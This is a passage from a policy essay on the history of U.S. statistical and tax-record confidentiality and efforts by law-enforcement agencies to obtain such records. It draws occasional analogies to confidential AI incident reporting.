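Brownell tried again in August, proposing that his staff study all the records and make a tentative selection, and that the two departments then discuss which ones it was appropriate to use. This conceded very little, since his staff would already have read everything. Ankeny objected again, but this time his superiors overruled him, although the law had not changed since March. On September 5 the acting secretary wrote that the department would be "guided by your opinion" and had ordered its bureaus to open their files. Anderson and Seltzer find the reversal unsurprising, because Brownell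 was Eisenhower's main domestic policy adviser and had overseen his 1952 election campaign.

In April 1958, the Justice Department also requested copies of individual companies' survey forms for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny suggested that it subpoena the companies instead. He pointed out that a few firms produced most of the oil, so the statistics would be worthless if even one large firm stopped answering. In May the grand jury indicted 29 oil companies, and by the summer Ankeny's superiors were again ordering him to give the Justice Department access.

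The Budget Bureau's statistics office intervened that August without success. On November 28 Peyton Stapp, one of its officials, conceded the failure in a memo to the deputy budget director. The Interior Secretary had justified the release by citing the grand jury's subpoena power, the argument that Linnenberg had rejected in 1945. Stapp had assumed that only the Budget Bureau could approve a transfer under the fourth condition. He now concluded that the agency that had collected the information could decide for itself.

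Stapp did not want to send the Interior Secretary a written protest, because the Budget Bureau would then have to fight the decision or go on record as accepting it. He proposed a general policy against such transfers, without mentioning this case. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", he wrote, because companies might stop cooperating with government surveys in general if they found out. The deputy director doubted that the Budget Bureau could impose a binding rule, and suggested a statement discouraging law-enforcement agencies from making such requests.

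Stapp was probably right about how companies would react. But his approach left them answering surveys without knowing that a similar promise had failed. A company that reports in confidence may have no way of learning that another agency has read its report, and the officials who know may think they have a good reason to keep quiet. Stapp wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which such data had gone to law enforcement. The Justice Department gained little from the dispute over the Bureau of Mines data. In February 1960 a judge acquitted the oil companies as soon as the prosecution had finished presenting its case, and Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute played any part in the trial.

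### Why the FTC wanted a duplicate

Investigators had more trouble getting company reports from the Census Bureau. Ed Goldfield, an assistant director there in the 1950s, recalled in a 1991 interview that FTC staff had brought him a list of companies whose census forms they wanted to see. He refused, and told them they could get the same information by copying a blank census form, putting the FTC's name on it and sending it to the companies.

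The FTC staff said this would not be good enough, because a company filled in a census form honestly, expecting no harm from it, whereas answering the FTC was like testifying against itself. They wanted to produce the census form in court and show what the company had "honestly reported against itself". Goldfield was on the other side of the dispute and was speaking more than thirty years later, so his account may be neater than the actual conversation. But it would explain why an agency that could demand the figures directly spent years fighting over a duplicate.

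The Census Bureau sent companies a spare copy of each form, marked "Keep this copy for your files", so that they could answer queries and fill in the next form consistently. The FTC could not get the original from the bureau, but it could order the company to produce the copy. Some companies challenged these orders, and the courts disagreed with each other. In 1960 a federal appeals court in Chicago protected the copies held by Beatrice Foods, writing that "The United States has given its word and should be permitted to keep it." Later that year an appeals court in New York ordered the St. Regis Paper Company to hand over its copies.

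### St. Regis in the Supreme Court

The FTC had been investigating St. Regis's purchases of other companies since 1956. The company resisted for years, but by April 1960 it had complied with every request except the one for its copies of its 1958 census reports. It faced a penalty of $100 for each day of default, and the total had reached nearly $57,000 when the Supreme Court stopped the penalty from accruing.

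The Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court, told the justices that federal agencies were "at loggerheads". The Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Budget Bureau thought the copies were protected, but the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division did not. He concluded that, on balance, St. Regis did not have to produce them. In December 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court (1961) disagreed by six votes to three and ordered the company to hand them over.

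Justice Tom Clark based the majority opinion on the wording of the census law. Section 9 restricts what officials may do with the reports they receive, but it does not make the information secret everywhere. Even the Solicitor General admitted that the section, read literally, went no further. Clark held that courts should not suppress useful evidence unless a statute, strictly read, requires it. He noted that Congress had written such a statute when it barred railway and motor-carrier accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages. Tax law also required the tax office to keep returns confidential but left the taxpayer's own copy open to discovery. The promises on the census form and in a presidential proclamation could not extend the protection that Congress had enacted.

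Clark added that the FTC could have ordered St. Regis to supply the same information in a special report, so it was only getting that information "in a form already prepared". If Goldfield's account is right, this is the weakest part of the opinion, because the FTC valued the copy for its candour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later made a similar point, arguing that companies gave the Census Bureau estimates and approximations that the law did not require, and that they were unlikely to risk giving those to the FTC.

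In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black focused on the government's promise, stated on the census form, that a company's report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". The Census Bureau does none of those things, so Black reasoned that the promise had to bind the agencies that do. He accused the majority of letting the government escape its promise through "picayunish haggling". Few companies would have guessed from the form's wording that the FTC could take an identical copy from their own files, although the majority could have replied that the promise still stopped the bureau from giving the original to a regulator.

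Clark's private papers suggest that confidentiality was a secondary concern for him. Anderson and Seltzer found that he devoted seven pages of an eight-page memo to St. Regis's obstruction of the FTC and to fines, and the last page to the census reports. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that the issue was "not so terribly important", partly because a company that wanted to thwart the FTC could destroy its copies.

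### The effect on companies' answers

Some companies did destroy them. In the summer of 1962 a House subcommittee held hearings on several bills to reverse the St. Regis decision. The hearing record, the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962), contains the government's evidence of the damage. Richard Scammon, the census director, testified that only about 75 percent of large companies were answering a new monthly survey of retail sales. Before the decision, more than 90 percent of very large retailers had generally cooperated. In one typical week, his officials tried to persuade seven large companies to take part, and all seven brought up the decision.

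Scammon admitted that he could not measure exactly how much of the drop was due to the ruling, because he was comparing a new survey with established ones and companies that disliked filling in forms could now use the ruling as an excuse. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which depended on voluntary answers and was not involved in the case, had also begun to hear from worried businesses, which its commissioner called an "ominous minority".

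The FTC disputed that companies minded handing over copies of their census reports. Over the previous three years it had let well over 100 companies choose between supplying the information afresh and sending photocopies of those reports, and a quick check of its files found none that had objected to sending photocopies. This shows that many companies were happy to avoid extra work when they had a choice, but it is weaker evidence about companies with something to hide, or about St. Regis, which had no such choice.

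Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was the strongest opponent of the bills. He wanted more sharing than the Court had allowed. He said that antitrust cases depend heavily on a company's market share, and that census figures were the best evidence of it. Defendants would attack the FTC's own surveys as incomplete, and figures that a company reconstructed for the FTC often did not match the categories used in the industry totals. Celler thought Congress should open the original census returns to antitrust enforcers as well, because otherwise, he said, departments of the same government would be playing "blind man's buff" with one another.

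He did not accept that companies would start to lie. Congress had made it a crime to withhold or falsify census answers, and a company would find it harder to fool several agencies than one. He added that the figures might become more accurate if the loss of confidentiality led lawyers to check the forms before companies submitted them.

Scammon had a good reply for voluntary surveys, which companies could decline to answer. Even for compulsory ones, the bureau had no enforcement agents of its own, and it wanted figures quickly, which often meant estimates from a junior employee rather than audited numbers approved by a lawyer. He argued that the FTC would suffer most if companies stopped being candid, since it wanted the data for their reliability.

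Celler was right that confidentiality can harm other people by hiding evidence of real wrongdoing. A firewall around reports of dangerous AI incidents could likewise keep useful evidence from investigators with a good reason to want it.

### What the 1962 amendment protected

Congress sided with the Census Bureau, and President Kennedy signed the amendment to Title 13 on October 15, 1962. The amendment forbids any government agency or official, except the Secretary of Commerce in carrying out the census law, to require a company to hand over its retained copy of a census report "for any reason". It makes the copies immune from legal process and bars their use as evidence unless the company consents. It has no exception for antitrust enforcement or national security.

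The protection was strong but, at the administration's insistence, very narrow. The main bill had originally covered copies of "information, reports, and other data". The Budget Bureau wanted this cut to "census reports", so that nobody could claim a company's underlying records had also become secret. The Justice Department accepted the new protection on that condition. According to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, when one congressman asked whether the bill would protect a separate page if a company wrote "See attached sheet" on its census form, the Budget Bureau's witness said it would not.

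After the amendment, the FTC could still send St. Regis a questionnaire with the same questions as the census form, or subpoena the sales ledgers behind the answers. But it could no longer get the company's frank summary of its own position, so the amendment worked well against an agency that wanted an admission to show in court.

A legislature can protect the company's copy of a report as well as the agency's in a sentence or two, as Congress did, but only if it recognizes the need. An AI developer's incident report appeals to investigators for much the same reason as a census form, because the developer has already decided what went wrong and described it in its own words. Even so, an amendment like the one of 1962 would restrict a security agency less than it did the FTC, since the agency can learn what a model can do from test results, without any admission from the developer.

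Congressman Morris Udall noticed another gap during the hearings. Courts sometimes ordered people to request copies of their tax returns from the tax authorities and hand them over, and he thought a court could do the same with census reports. Scammon confirmed that the Census Bureau would normally send a company a copy of its own report on request. The amendment protects copies that a company has "retained", but does not expressly deal with copies it gets from the bureau.

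### Energy data and the 1991 opinion

The 1962 amendment did not cover statistics collected outside the Census Bureau. The Budget Bureau had considered a broader law but decided to deal with the census first, and Congress did not pass a general law on statistical confidentiality until 2002. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the oil industry clashed again over the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency.

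In 1979 Shell and other oil companies sued over a new EIA financial questionnaire, claiming that the Justice Department and the FTC had influenced its design to collect evidence for antitrust cases. The EIA's rules for the questionnaire explicitly provided for sharing with other agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), the EIA had to give a company ten days' written notice before letting a named agency see its individual data. The company could not veto the disclosure, but notice would have given it time to object or go to court, which the oil companies in the Bureau of Mines case never had.

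The companies lost, and in March 1981 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, writing that the EIA was compelling 27 companies to answer 7,200 separate requests for information about almost every aspect of their finances. The Department of Energy then released the answers on request to other agencies, including the antitrust offices of the Justice Department and the FTC.

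During the 1980s the Justice Department also read other confidentiality rules in ways that left room for sharing inside government. In *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984*, it found that the law's confidentiality clause did not expressly prohibit the non-public disclosure between departments at issue. An earlier opinion from the Department of Justice (1981) addressed whether information the Commerce Department collected from exporters could routinely go to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it could if the Secretary of Commerce found that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The President could direct the Secretary to make that finding.

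The EIA eventually refused a request. Heating-oil prices jumped in December 1989, and oil prices rose again during the Persian Gulf crisis. The Justice Department opened investigations into possible price-fixing and asked the EIA for data on individual companies. The EIA replied that it was a statistical agency and that law enforcement should not use its confidential data. At first this worked, and the Justice Department closed its investigation without the data.

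But the department reopened the question and, in March 1991, issued an opinion against the EIA. It concluded that the law required the EIA to give any data it collected, even companies' proprietary information, to any federal agency that requested the data for official use, including law enforcement.

The 1991 opinion went further than the Bureau of Mines case because it left the EIA no right to refuse, whereas the Interior Department had been able to refuse in 1957 and did so once. The opinion's wording would also have allowed a request from an intelligence agency as easily as one from a price-fixing investigator. In 2005 Anderson and Seltzer found that the EIA's website still presented the opinion as the agency's policy.

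## Statistical records since 2001

In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators and intelligence agencies broader powers. One section opened confidential records at the Department of Education. Another let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible things", but in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that this did not include census records. Since 2025, the main disputes have been about what the Census Bureau does with its own data, rather than about other agencies' demands for it.

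### Two sections of the Patriot Act

Section 508 let the Attorney General, or a senior official he chose, apply for a court order requiring the Secretary of Education to let the Justice Department collect Department of Education records. The judge heard only the government's side. The Justice Department could then keep, use and share the records for certain terrorism investigations and prosecutions. They included individual answers that the National Center for Education Statistics had collected under a promise of confidentiality. Congress repealed the original section in 2002 but put a similar power elsewhere in the law.

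The section's override clause was narrower than the one in the Second War Powers Act, which opened census records in 1942. It applied "notwithstanding" particular confidentiality provisions rather than all laws, and a judge had to approve each order. The 1942 act had required only a letter from one department head to another.

Section 215 gave the FBI a more general power:

| | Section 508 | Section 215 |
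|---|---|---|
| Records | Confidential education records held by the Department of Education | "Any tangible things", including books, papers and documents |
| Who applies | The Attorney General or a high-ranking designee | The FBI director or a designee |
| Purpose | Certain terrorism investigations and prosecutions | Foreign intelligence, counter-terrorism and counter-espionage investigations |
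| Earlier confidentiality laws | Overrides specified provisions | Does not mention them |

The Commerce Department's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, whether any part of the Patriot Act could force the Secretary of Commerce to hand over protected census information. In *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), the office answered that no part of it could. Only section 215 gave the office much difficulty.

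### The argument for clear words

The office conceded that "any tangible things" could literally cover census records. It rejected that reading because, it wrote, the executive branch had presumed for more than sixty years that a general law on access to information leaves the specific protection of census answers in place. Under that presumption, Congress must say so clearly if it wants to remove the protection.

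The presumption goes back to 1944, although section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act had already suspended much of the protection by then. A law on the National Archives had put all government records under the Archivist's charge and repealed "all" inconsistent laws. The Acting Attorney General decided that the Archivist could store census records but not release them, because a general law would need "very clear language" to abandon census confidentiality. In 1962 his successor applied similar reasoning to voluntary surveys. Earlier census laws had expressly made the answers confidential, but the 1954 law did not. He concluded that Congress would have explained so large a change if it had intended one.

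In a 1999 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel considered a law that barred federal, state and local bodies from restricting the exchange of information about anyone's immigration status with the immigration service. The office relied mainly on the narrow point that the law did not address Congress itself, but it added that Congress would have spoken "with particular clarity" if it had wanted to open census records.

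A law can be clear enough to permit the release of census records without using the word "census". In 1973 the office considered an archives law under which statutory restrictions on old records generally expired after fifty years. It decided that the law was clear enough to let the Archivist release census records after fifty years, despite an agreement with the Census Bureau to wait seventy-two. Congress gave the agreement legal force in 1978.

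Section 215 did not mention the census, repeal any confidentiality law or apply "notwithstanding" other provisions, although Congress had written an override clause into section 508 of the same act. Congress had added several express exceptions to the census law over the years, but none for section 215. In the 2001 debates, senators worried about library, school and medical records, but nobody mentioned the census.

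The office also cited the rule that a specific law prevails over a general one unless Congress intended otherwise. It had used this rule in 1988 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from giving companies' trade secrets to Congress's auditor, and had protected vehicle-safety records on similar grounds in 1980. The rule could help a company that reports to an AI regulator under a specific confidentiality law. But the company's reports would lack the century of statutes and court decisions that protects census records, so the company would be safer if the AI law required any later exception to mention that law by name.

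### The dissent and the opinion's limits

The FBI agreed with the Commerce Department, even though its own officials would have applied for the orders. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division also agreed, and its Criminal Division offered no view. The National Security Division dissented, arguing that section 215 might allow a court to order the Secretary to produce census information. It cited a clause calling for the act's provisions to be given "maximum effect". The Office of Legal Counsel replied that this clause applied only to provisions held invalid.

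The division had better arguments from the legislative record. When Congress renewed section 215, it required approval from especially senior FBI officials for requests involving some sensitive records, including tax returns and education records. Strict federal laws protect many of these records, so Congress may have assumed that section 215 could override such laws without naming them. However, Congress could instead have meant copies in private hands, such as an accountant's files. The division's position also had support from 2001, when the Senate rejected an amendment that would have exempted records protected by any federal or state law on access for intelligence or law enforcement.

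The office answered that neither the list nor the debate on the amendment mentioned the census. This argument is persuasive only if census records deserve a presumption that other confidential records do not. Accordingly, the office expressly left open whether section 215 overrode other confidentiality laws.

The opinion also covered only information held by the Commerce Department, not copies kept by respondents or anything the government might learn through surveillance. It assumed, without deciding, that a section 215 order could be directed at a federal agency. Because the opinion was legal advice within the executive branch, a later administration could withdraw it and a court would not have to follow it.

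The government read section 215 very differently for telephone records. From 2006, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used it to approve the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2008 the court ruled that section 215 applied to those records despite a separate law restricting their disclosure. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection under the section.

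Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The FBI went back to an older, narrower power to obtain certain business records, except in investigations that had begun before the lapse or concerned earlier offences. The reasoning in the 2010 opinion still applies to any general access law that does not mention the census.

### Arab ancestry by postal code

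An agency that wanted only statistics could get them without section 215. The Census Bureau prepared tables on people of Arab ancestry for customs officials in August 2002 and December 2003. The officials' agency joined the Department of Homeland Security between the two requests. The first table listed cities with at least 1,000 Arab American residents. The second broke down the figures by postal code and origin, such as Egyptian, Iraqi or Lebanese. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, obtained the correspondence through a freedom-of-information request and published it in 2004.

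Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs and leaflets in Arabic. Data on national origins by postal code seem more detailed than the officials needed for that, but this does not prove they had another purpose.

The transfer was lawful because the tables contained no individual answers and Title 13 permits such special tabulations. Officials could have compiled similar figures from the published results of the 2000 census. But the tables were a modern example of what Anderson and Seltzer call "meso data", and many Arab Americans saw the resemblance to the block counts of 1942.

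The bureau responded by requiring a senior official to approve any special table that a law-enforcement or intelligence agency requested on a sensitive group. The official could refuse the request but could not stop the agency from downloading published tables.

### CIPSEA and its pledge

Congress passed a general law on statistical confidentiality, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), in December 2002. It gave legal force to the kind of promise that the Bureau of Mines had printed on its questionnaires. Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in a 2018 law on the use of evidence in government, which the President signed in January 2019.

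The rules of the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act now appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2022). If an agency acquires information under a pledge of confidentiality and for "exclusively statistical purposes", its staff may use it only for those purposes. They need the respondent's informed consent to disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose.

The act also restricts disclosures by the Energy Information Administration, which had lost its dispute with the Justice Department in 1991. If the agency collects data under a pledge of confidentiality and designates them for statistical use only, the energy laws no longer allow it to disclose them in identifiable form for other purposes. Data it collects without such a pledge do not get this protection.

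CIPSEA defines a nonstatistical purpose as any use of identifiable data that is not statistical, including use for any "administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory" or other purpose that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent. Releasing the data under the Freedom of Information Act also counts as nonstatistical. Data are identifiable if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly, so removing a company's name may not be enough.

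The penalties are heavier than the $5,000 fine named in the census law. Under the U.S. Code, a sworn official, employee or agent who knowingly and wilfully makes a prohibited disclosure commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

Any federal agency, not only the statistical agencies designated by the Office of Management and Budget, can give the pledge if it collects the information on these terms, according to an official summary, *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (2002)*. A statistical agency may also collect information for other purposes where the law allows, but it must keep that information distinct, and the U.S. Code requires it to warn the public before collecting it. Under the act's own narrow exception for law enforcement, an agency may give investigators confidential answers to help prosecute someone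 for supplying false statistical information, unless another law forbids it.

A regulator cannot normally use CIPSEA for the reports it acts on, because acting on them is a nonstatistical purpose. If the Commerce Department gave an AI developer a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge for a report about a stolen model, it could not use the report to order a fix, impose a fine or alert the police without the developer's consent. If it planned to do any of these things when it collected the report, it could not honestly give the pledge. The department could run a separate statistical survey of near misses under CIPSEA, but it would still need ordinary reports about actual incidents. The state offices that receive reports under California's and New York's laws cannot use CIPSEA, because it applies only to federal agencies.

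A later law can override even a CIPSEA pledge. The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 let the Department of Homeland Security inspect internet traffic to and from agencies' computers, even if other laws would have barred the agencies from disclosing it. Statistical agencies had to revise their pledges because they could no longer promise that only their own sworn staff would see answers sent online. The intrusion was much narrower than the one in 1942, since the department could use what it saw only for cybersecurity. When Congress re-enacted CIPSEA, it provided that inconsistent laws passed since December 2002 would still override it.

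### The order against information silos

In March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which told agencies to remove barriers to sharing data. Agency heads had to give officials chosen by the President or by the agencies "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies also had thirty days to withdraw or change any guidance that hindered sharing. The order's stated aims were to reduce bureaucratic duplication and better detect overpayments and fraud. The Budget Director had used the same argument about duplication in 1942 to defend the Federal Reports Act.

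According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the order authorises agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records. Privacy groups feared that officials would build a central store of personal information and use it for purposes unrelated to fraud.

The order did not, by its terms, open individual census answers. It required access only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and Title 13 is a law that the President cannot repeal by executive order. But the order did supersede earlier executive orders, and rules under the President's direct control, that blocked the sharing it called for. Roosevelt's 1942 limits on wartime census requests came from an executive order, so a later President could have removed them with another. If an AI agency's confidentiality rules rested only on guidance, an order like this one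 could require the agency to change them within a month.

In December 2025, Representative Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to turn the order into a statute. A statute could override Title 13, but under the reasoning of the 2010 opinion it would have to do so clearly, and a general command to share records "consistent with law" would not be enough.

The Commerce Department has since expanded its sharing with other departments. *Commerce Shares Records with Treasury to Zap Fraud and Wrong Payments* (2026), from the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, reports that in January 2026 the department gave notice that it would make 16 systems of records available to the Treasury's Do Not Pay service. The stated aim was to identify, prevent or recover improper payments. The notice is not evidence that identifiable census answers left the Census Bureau. Title 13 has no exception for payment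 checks, so sharing those answers would have been unlawful.

The department was still working to link its data that autumn. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) covered this work and a proposed census overhaul that would drop the questions on race and change who counts as living in the country.

### The ban on statistical noise

Published tables can reveal individual answers even when no agency hands over a record. With enough exact tables, someone can work out which combination of individual records would produce them, then match those records to commercial files that contain names. The Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that Census Bureau tests found that more than 52 million people in the 2010 census could be re-identified by linking census records to commercial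 data.

For the 2020 census, the bureau therefore adopted differential privacy, a method that adds a measured amount of random noise to the figures. The bureau left the state population totals used to allocate seats in Congress exact but changed the more detailed figures used to draw voting districts. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop it from using the method.

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in all new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, both agencies should prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, such as by rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, when coarsening is prohibited by law or would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. According to The Census Project's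 *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026), Census Bureau leaders also read the ban as covering the swapping of households between areas, which the bureau used in the three censuses before 2020.

The department argues that the public should get accurate statistics. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about whether the figures were accurate and trustworthy. A town that knows its own population has good reason to distrust a published count that the bureau has deliberately changed.

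Critics expect the ban to reduce either privacy or the amount of useful data. Many data experts think the bureau will find it harder, perhaps impossible, to protect people while publishing useful figures for small areas and groups, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau has called insufficient. Participants at a Census Project session objected that the department had bypassed the public consultation and expert review that usually precede such a large change.

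The ban changed the bureau's methods, but it did not give anyone access to individual answers. Title 13 still applies to everything the bureau publishes from those answers, and the Department of Commerce wrote that nobody should interpret its policy as conflicting with any law. The main drawback of coarsening the figures enough is lost detail, but unless the bureau does so, a security agency could use the published tables to identify people without asking the bureau for anything.

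The effects will take several years to appear. The Census Bureau plans to release a trial set of census tables in mid-2027 and to finish changing its largest annual survey, the American Community Survey, by 2029. Products already published will stay as they are. Bureau employees may still use noise in working papers and journal articles if they state that the views are their own. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now, because the states that supply the records require it in their agreements.

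### The analysis of noncitizen voters

On August 18, 2026, the Census Bureau released *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*. It reported that over 24,000 noncitizens and over 128 million citizens voted in the 2020 presidential election. President Trump said the analysis proved that thousands of people had voted illegally.

The analysts started with a commercial file of voters and matched it to federal records, mainly on immigration, visas and Social Security. An anonymous key for each person replaced names and Social Security numbers. The analysts counted anyone who appeared in a noncitizen source as a noncitizen unless they also found evidence of citizenship. This check excluded about 63,800 former green-card holders who had become citizens before the election. The bureau published rounded totals by state and by country of birth.

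Nothing in the analysis shows that identifiable Title 13 data left the bureau. The bureau received other agencies' records and released only totals. It says its analysts had no access to names or other identifying information, and the sources it lists do not include census answers. The changes were in how the bureau used its records and who did the work.

Career civil servants did not carry out the analysis, according to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), and the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the President. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee wrote to the bureau that at least six people affiliated with the institute had joined a larger project to evaluate the quality of census data (Oversight Democrats, 2026). They believed that project might be using census data for the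 voting analysis and other research.

This may not have broken the limits on sharing. The Congressional Research Service explains that the sworn outsiders who may work with census records can include employees of private organisations. A department that cannot lawfully send records to an outside group may therefore be able to swear in its members as staff. Protection then depends on rules about how the records are used, because the new staff are already inside the firewall.

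The bureau says the analysis is authorized by a section of Title 13 on crime statistics, which dates to 1902. It also argues that it is uniquely able to measure election crime because it holds the executive branch's most comprehensive library of administrative records. The Oversight Democrats reply that the section only permits collecting information in the census every ten years, not merging government and commercial files between censuses. Their argument seems too strong, since the section also lets the Secretary compile and publish crime statistics every year. It is less clear whether that power covers checking individual voters against immigration files.

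The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, regarded a Census Bureau study of individual voters' eligibility as unprecedented. The American Statistical Association (2026) called the work a non-statistical use far outside the bureau's mission and urged the bureau to withdraw it. It cited Title 13 and statistical agencies' duty to do credible, accurate and objective work. O'Hara, in *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting*, objected that analysts had apparently gained access to highly sensitive records for political gain.

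Proving that the use was non-statistical is harder than these critics suggest. A count of noncitizen voters by state fits CIPSEA's definition of a statistical purpose, even if the motive is political, because it describes a group without naming anyone in it. The use would clearly be non-statistical if the bureau linked the 24,000 records back to names and sent a list to prosecutors.

The objection about quality is stronger. The figure is about two in every 10,000 voters analysed, so a small number of wrong matches could account for all of it. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, told NPR that census data cannot be reliably matched to voter data. The Oversight Democrats noted that the commercial voter file had no Social Security numbers and that the bureau had not explained what it meant by a "high-confidence" match.

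Carolyn Carlson, president of the company that supplied the voter file, told News From The States that she had provided the data for a project to prevent an undercount of minority voters in the 2030 census. She was surprised to see them in a study of noncitizen voting. The case shows that an agency can use data for a purpose far from the supplier's without passing them to anyone else, though Carlson's surprise does not prove that the bureau broke its agreement with the company.

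Tax law may impose a further limit. The analysts treated having an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, as a sign that someone was not a citizen. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS may share return information with the Census Bureau only for structuring the census and for related statistical work. If the taxpayer numbers came from tax returns, the bureau would have to show that looking for illegal votes counts as such work.

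## Tax returns and the IRS agreement with immigration enforcement

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns confidential, with exceptions that list who may see them. The section is a closer model for an AI reporting law than the census law is, because the IRS uses what people tell it to audit them, bill them and sometimes help prosecute them. In August 2025 the IRS relied on one of the exceptions to send about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. Courts have blocked further transfers since ICE received those addresses.

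### The law Congress wrote after Watergate

Until the 1970s, the executive branch largely decided which agencies could read tax returns. The IRS sent other agencies roughly 80 million transcripts a year, and Senator Lowell Weicker called it a "lending library" for the rest of the government. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *Corrected Brief of 115 Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2026) quotes Weicker and cites a Senate report, which explained that other agencies naturally went to the IRS first because it probably had more information about people than any other agency. Then the Watergate investigations revealed that Richard Nixon's White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list", partly by using tax information.

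Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which rewrote section 6103. Returns and "return information" are now confidential unless the statute itself allows a disclosure, so neither the President nor the Treasury Secretary can add an exception. Return information includes a taxpayer's name, address, income and debts, and almost anything else the IRS receives or prepares about a return. The exceptions take up thirteen subsections.

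The law also generally requires the IRS to keep permanent records of the requests it receives and the information it releases. An agency that receives tax information must store it securely and limit who sees it. When a criminal investigator has finished with the information, the agency must return it, make it undisclosable or keep protecting it, a rule the wartime census law of 1942 lacked.

An official who wilfully discloses return information without authority commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison. Taxpayers can also sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even if the official was only negligent. But they first have to find out about the disclosure, and they cannot recover damages if it resulted from a good-faith misreading of section 6103.

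### Court orders and written requests

How criminal investigators can get tax information depends mainly on where the IRS got it. If it came from the taxpayer, such as income reported on a return, a federal prosecutor needs a court order under section 6103(i)(1). The judge hears only the government's side, but must find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the information may be relevant to it. Prosecutors need a similar order to use tax records to find a fugitive.

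If the information came from someone else, such as an employer or a bank, an agency can use section 6103(i)(2), which requires a written request but no judge. Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, an appeals court opinion on the ICE agreement, sets out the conditions:

- The request must come from the head of a federal agency, an agency's inspector general or one of several listed Justice Department officials.
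- It must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law under investigation and the "specific reason" why the information may be relevant.
- The IRS may give the information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or in a resulting case, and they may use it only for that purpose.

Under the statute, the IRS "shall" disclose the information if a request meets every condition. The IRS therefore has no more right to refuse a valid request than the Energy Information Administration had under the Justice Department's 1991 opinion. The taxpayer's protection lies in the difficulty of making a valid request.

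A taxpayer writes an address on the return, so an investigator would ordinarily need a court order to get it. But in 1978 Congress added a sentence providing that, for written requests, a taxpayer's identity, which includes a name, mailing address and taxpayer number, does not count as information the taxpayer supplied. A Senate report explained that the IRS had to be able to say whose records it was sending. Neither the new sentence nor the report dealt with an agency that wanted only the address.

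### How the IRS used to read the law

For years the IRS told the public and its own staff that agencies could not request addresses alone. Its 2012 guide to disclosure law said such requests did not comply with the section. Its staff manual called them invalid, reasoning that an agency had to supply an address to make a request.

In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted the IRS to provide addresses for roughly 500,000 men it suspected of failing to register for a possible military draft. The deputy chief counsel of the IRS wrote that the "more defensible" position was that the agency could not disclose the addresses. The Treasury's general counsel warned that a transfer would look like a challenge to Congress, because the House had voted the year before to strike out a provision authorising it.

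But the IRS's published position was firmer than its lawyers' private views. Edwards quotes internal memoranda in which the lawyers conceded that either interpretation was possible. He also cites a 1981 report in which the Senate Armed Services Committee assumed that the draft authorities could already get current addresses through section 6103(i)(2).

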